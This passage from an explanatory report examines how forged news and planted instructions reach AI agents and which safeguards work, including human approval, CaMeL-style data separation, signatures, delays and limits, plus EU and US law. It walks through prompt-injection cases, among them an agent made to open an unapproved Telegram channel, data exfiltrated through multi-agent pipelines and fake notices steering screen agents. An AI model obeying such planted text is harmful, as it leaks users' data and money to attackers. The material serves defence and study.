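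Dependencies at other companies are hidden for a similar reason. Two news suppliers may rely on the same source, as happened with the false tariff headline. A customer may start using an agent to write to the firm's own agent, so the pipeline now includes a system the firm didn't choose and can't inspect. The firm can ask its suppliers where their data come from and whether they will take part in a joint test. If they refuse, it can build imitations of their agents, but the results then depend on how closely the imitations match the real ones.

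Changes after the audit are probably the most common problem. Reid and colleagues warn that a new prompt or tool in effect produces a different agent, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that changes to the documents an agent searches can pass straight into its output. An auditor who examined Bankrbot before its rewrite would have marked the block on Grok's replies as a check, and the map would still have shown that check after the block was gone.

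Some agents can add a path themselves. The Gradient Institute describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which planted instructions made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted the attacker's messages through Telegram, a channel its owner had never approved.

An operator can catch some of these changes with little extra work by saving the planted items and rerunning them whenever somebody changes a model, prompt, tool, permission or data source. The operator also needs to recalculate the exposure, even if nobody changes the software. If the investment firm grew from 50 accounts to 500, its map and coupling depth would stay the same, but eight minutes of false trading would send out $80 million of orders.

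## Which safeguards stop a bad output from becoming an action, and what does the law require?

No single safeguard stops every bad output. The most common one is to ask a person to approve each action, but in a test with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. Designs that keep outsiders' text separate from commands stop nearly all hidden instructions but let false facts through. Delays and limits reduce the damage from both, but they also slow down genuine actions. The law requires some firms to use some of these measures, but it is unclear who has to pay when a stranger posts a lie and other people's agents trade on it.

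### How often people catch a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

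People who approve agents' requests seem to behave the same way. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

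An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects. But the company's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The check also depends on whether an action fits what the user wants, so it probably wouldn't stop a trading agent from selling on a forged report, since its owner told it to trade on news.

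An approval request may also leave out what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless.

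Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
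| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The better arrangement may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused one in seven legitimate ones. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably do worse.

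Setting rules in advance can reduce the number of requests, but it may also let more unwanted actions through. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, while those who first set rules for four kinds of action blocked only about 40%.

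The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask me". When the assistant then asked about an action outside its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so these rates don't show how people would respond to an attack.

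### When approval becomes a formality

Approval works best when the reviewer gets few requests, has enough time and can see evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Most agents ask for permission too often to meet the first condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 software practitioners. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

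Sending more actions to a reviewer can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a tiring reviewer. The number of harmful actions the reviewer stops is

harmful actions sent to the reviewer × share that the reviewer catches

A reviewer can stop more harmful actions by checking fewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If a filter sends the 20 riskiest to a reviewer, they might include eight harmful ones, and a careful reviewer who catches 75% stops six. If the filter sends 500, they might include all ten, but a tired reviewer who catches 10% stops only one. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's figures also suggest that people review more closely when they have less to review. Users of its agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans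 may need changes more often, but users also see far fewer of them and can judge the whole task at once.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes conflicting findings in earlier research on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. A reviewer still needs enough time to check details such as a supplier's usual bank account. A good review screen would show that the account number on an invoice came from the email and doesn't match the firm's records.

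*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employers train reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and make sure that reviewers can overrule it without hurting their careers. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of invoices processed, for example, has a reason to approve them all.

### What waiting costs

At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, one employee would need about half an hour to approve a sale in each of 50 accounts. The stock market's fall and recovery after the 2013 AP hoax took about five minutes. But if all 50 orders depend on the same report, the employee can check it once and then release or cancel the orders together.

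Whether a trading agent should wait for a check depends on how often such reports are false. Waiting pays if

f × c × L > (1 − f) × D

where f is the share of reports that are false, c the share of those that the check catches, L the loss from acting on a false report, and D the loss from acting late on a true one. Suppose an account holds $20,000 of a stock, acting on a false report costs $1,000, and the check catches 80% of false reports. If 2% of reports are false, waiting pays only if the delay costs less than about $16 on a true report. If half are false, it pays up to $800. Checking every news item would therefore be expensive, but it makes sense to check the unusual and dramatic reports that an attacker would forge.

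The formula leaves out the effect of other agents. When many of them sell at once, a pause can help their owners even if the news is true, as Wang and Saxena found in their simulated market.

There may be no time for a person to review an emergency warning. Strong earthquake waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so a town 100 kilometres away has less than 30 seconds. A 33-second review would end after the shaking had started. An automatic check, such as waiting until several measuring stations have detected the earthquake, is more suitable. A missile warning usually leaves minutes, which is enough time for a second officer to make a phone call, though nobody did so in Hawaii in 2018.

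### Separating data from commands

An operator can also build an agent so that outsiders' text never reaches the part that decides what to do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
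2. Another model reads outsiders' text. It can't use any tools and only returns values, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the operator's rules and can refuse.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a meeting time. An instruction planted in the messages to forward the user's files has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program has no such step. But the planted text can make the reading model return the attacker's address as Bob's. To prevent that, the operator needs a rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

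False facts are harder to stop. A trading agent might be programmed to read the news and sell a company's shares if police have arrested its chief executive. A forged report of an arrest would make the agent sell without changing its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They built a CaMeL-style agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, then placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement. Their extra checks, including a second model that examined the screen, didn't reliably stop such attacks.

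So separation would have blocked planted instructions, but these worked far less often than invented events in Wang and Saxena's trading tests. Separation is much more useful for agents that handle email, files or payments, because the attacker usually needs the agent to do something its user never asked for.

The protection has a high price in lost tasks. The results below come from different tests, so they don't rank the designs.

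| Design | Attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL around each of several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed, or 13.4 with the two strongest models |
| The same, with separation between agents too | Success fell to 0.0% | A further 3.2 points, or 0.85 with the two strongest models |
| One CaMeL agent with its rules switched on (Garby and colleagues) | None succeeded | Completed 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks, about half as many as without the rules |
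| Separation for agents that use a screen (Foerster and colleagues) | Planted text can't add steps, but fake notices still work | Kept at most 57% of a leading model's performance |

The 57% figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it was 28%. Stronger planning models lost less performance in most of these tests, so the loss will probably keep shrinking.

The first two rows come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In its example, an orchestrator agent gets a summary of job applicants from a database agent and tells a notification agent to send it to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. Neither of the first two planning models reads it, but the orchestrator's program pastes the summary, including the instruction, into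 its order to the notification agent. That agent treats the order as its user's request and also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

This is the weakness in the earlier example, where a stranger's email reaches a payment agent as "refund of $900 approved". Peters-Gill and colleagues addressed it by sending each order in two parts, a trusted instruction and a package of data that the next planning model can't read. With this protection, none of their attacks succeeded. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 had resisted all of them without any protection, so a more determined attacker might exceed the 12.9% success rate against the unprotected models.

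Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on an outsider's data. If a rule forbids payments whose amount or recipient comes from an untrusted document, the agent can't pay any invoice. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent that can mark such a value as trusted when the task needs it. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this beyond what such a defence can stop.

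Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan before anything runs. An operator can require, for example, that no plan isolates a computer without approval from the incident team. If a plan lacks that approval step, the software shows the planning model where the plan breaks the rule and asks for a new one. This guarantees that the plan includes an approval step, but not that the person reviewing it will notice a problem.

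### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. It can expose a false sender, but it can't show whether the message is true. Some of the hoaxes described earlier would have failed a signature check, and others would have passed.

| Case | Would a signature have helped? |
|---|---|
| Vinci, 2016 | Yes, if Vinci signed its releases and the journalists checked, because the forger had no key |
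| AP tweet, 2013 | Yes, if the AP kept its key apart from its Twitter account |
| Emulex, 2000 | Probably not, because the distributor's staff believed the forged release and would have signed it |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Only if readers checked the signed date, because the old article was genuine |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | No, because CNBC really did broadcast the claim |

The same limit applies to insurance photographs. A camera that signs its pictures can prove when it took them, but someone could still photograph another person's damaged car.

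A signature also protects only those who refuse unsigned messages, as npm failed to do with the unauthorised version of Cline.

### Delays, reversible actions and limits

Delays and limits work against false facts as well as hidden instructions because they don't depend on recognising the attack. Consider again the invented investment firm, where three forged invoices sent on a Friday night could empty a $600,000 account before Monday. The firm could introduce these rules:

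- Payments go out at once up to a total of $1,000 a day.
- Larger payments of up to $25,000 wait for one working day, and an employee can cancel them.
- Above that, an employee must first call the supplier on a number from the firm's own records.

The large forged invoices would still be waiting on Monday morning. An attacker who sent many small ones instead could take $1,000 a day for three days, or $3,000 in total. The first limit has to apply to the daily total, because otherwise the attacker could split $600,000 into 600 payments of $1,000. The firm's genuine suppliers would wait a day longer for most of their money, which is usually a minor inconvenience.

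A delay helps only if someone reviews the waiting payments, and an attacker could overwhelm that person with suspicious invoices.

Operators can make some actions reversible. For example, an agent can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Trades are harder to undo, but an agent can make them in stages. If it sells a tenth of a $20,000 holding immediately and the rest only after confirmation, a false report that lowers the price by 5% costs the owner $100 instead of $1,000. But if the report is true, the owner still holds the other nine tenths while the price falls.

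### What changed after the Vinci hoax

In response to the forged Vinci release, France's market regulator, the AMF, asked companies, news agencies and the stock exchange to tighten their procedures. Vinci's shares recovered most of their loss that day but still closed more than 4% down.

The AMF advised companies to send every release to the news agencies and to an authorised distributor at the same time, so that journalists could compare the two. It also recommended that they publish outside trading hours where possible, watch for websites with names similar to their own, and keep a denial ready to send. It encouraged news agencies to check the address a release came from, any certificate attached to it, and whether the authorised distributor had the same release. To help them, it planned to publish the names of the distributors each listed company used.

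Comparing a release with the distributor's copy is probably the most useful of these checks. A forger who can imitate a company's email would also have to deceive or break into the distributor. But the check takes time, and the Bloomberg journalists sent their first alerts about a minute after the release arrived.

The exchange, Euronext, paused trading in a large French share whenever its price moved more than 10%. On the day of the hoax, it paused trading in Vinci's shares twice on the way down and once on the way up. Two consecutive falls of 10% add up to 19%, which may explain how the shares lost 18% despite the pauses. The AMF asked Euronext to review the 10% threshold so that pauses would start sooner, and to set a minimum length for pauses to give people time to assess the situation.

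These were requests and recommendations. In its statement, the AMF said that Euronext was discussing possible changes with other European regulators, but it didn't mention any changes that Euronext or the news agencies had already made.

### What EU law requires

EU law has the most specific duties for trading firms. Under the MiFID II directive and its Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The regulation also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight Capital lacked this kind of automatic stop in 2012.

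A kill function can't undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. The duties apply to investment firms, so a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account doesn't have to build one and depends on the broker for any protection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, pricing for life and health insurance, and dispatching emergency services. It doesn't include share trading or handling motor insurance claims, so Article 14 doesn't cover those systems, even though a false output in them can do harm.

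The original Act applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Operators should check the Act's current amended text to see which date applies.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that another law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A customer whose insurer automatically refuses a large claim could probably rely on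 Article 22, but it isn't designed to protect an insurer that automatically pays a false claim.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. A company that only supplies the output may therefore have legal duties even though another company acts on it. EU data protection authorities say that human review counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority to change the decision. By that standard, an employee who approves nearly everything might not satisfy the law.

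### The questions to the SEC

US law has no comparable rule written for customers' trading agents, although brokers must still follow the Market Access Rule. On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these agents and asked for answers by 31 July.

The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information, planted instructions or social media rumours, and whether agents trained on similar data might trade alike. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funds and order sizes, approval of trades, or transaction logs. They also asked what liability agent developers have, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses somebody else's agent.

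*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response from the SEC by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since.

Before the letter, Atkins had praised the SEC for giving electronic trading systems flexible rules in the 1990s, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026). According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he had also rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules, but accepted that it could spread errors and the effects of bad actors faster. New limits specifically for trading agents therefore seem unlikely soon.

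### Who is liable when an attacker only posts a lie?

Suppose someone falsely posts that police have arrested a chief executive. In response, fifty people's AI agents each sell $20,000 of the company's shares at 5% below their value, so each owner loses $1,000. The attacker did not break into any system or give the agents any instructions.

The attacker is the clearest person to hold responsible. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone from spreading information that gives false signals about a share if they knew or should have known it was false, even if they don't trade. In the US, the SEC can bring a fraud case without proving that any particular investor relied on the lie. An investor who sues privately generally must show reliance, and it is uncertain how a court would treat an owner who never saw the post that their agent read. In practice, the attacker may also be anonymous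 or abroad, and few people will sue over $1,000.

A news organisation that repeats the lie can be liable too. Bloomberg was fined after the Vinci hoax, but a fine doesn't compensate investors. US law generally protects a social network from liability for what its users post.

The owners might bring a claim against their broker. According to Foster and Sherman, brokers state in their terms that they don't control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents, and warn that the agents may act on incomplete or outdated information. These terms make a claim harder, but they don't necessarily remove the broker's duties under securities law. Foster and Sherman call the division of responsibility between brokers, developers and investors uncertain. An owner would probably have a stronger case if the broker had ignored a limit the owner set than if the agent had acted on a false report.

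A claim against the agent's developer would face a similar problem, because the agent did what its owner asked. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a bad trade.

Unless one of these claims succeeds, the owners bear the loss, because the buyers of their shares did nothing wrong and the trades normally stand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains why such losses are hard to prevent. A single organisation can set rules for its own agents, and a group of organisations can agree on shared rules, but on the open internet nobody governs both the stranger who posts and the agents that read the post. Limits set beforehand by an owner or broker are therefore likely to protect owners better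 than a legal claim afterwards.
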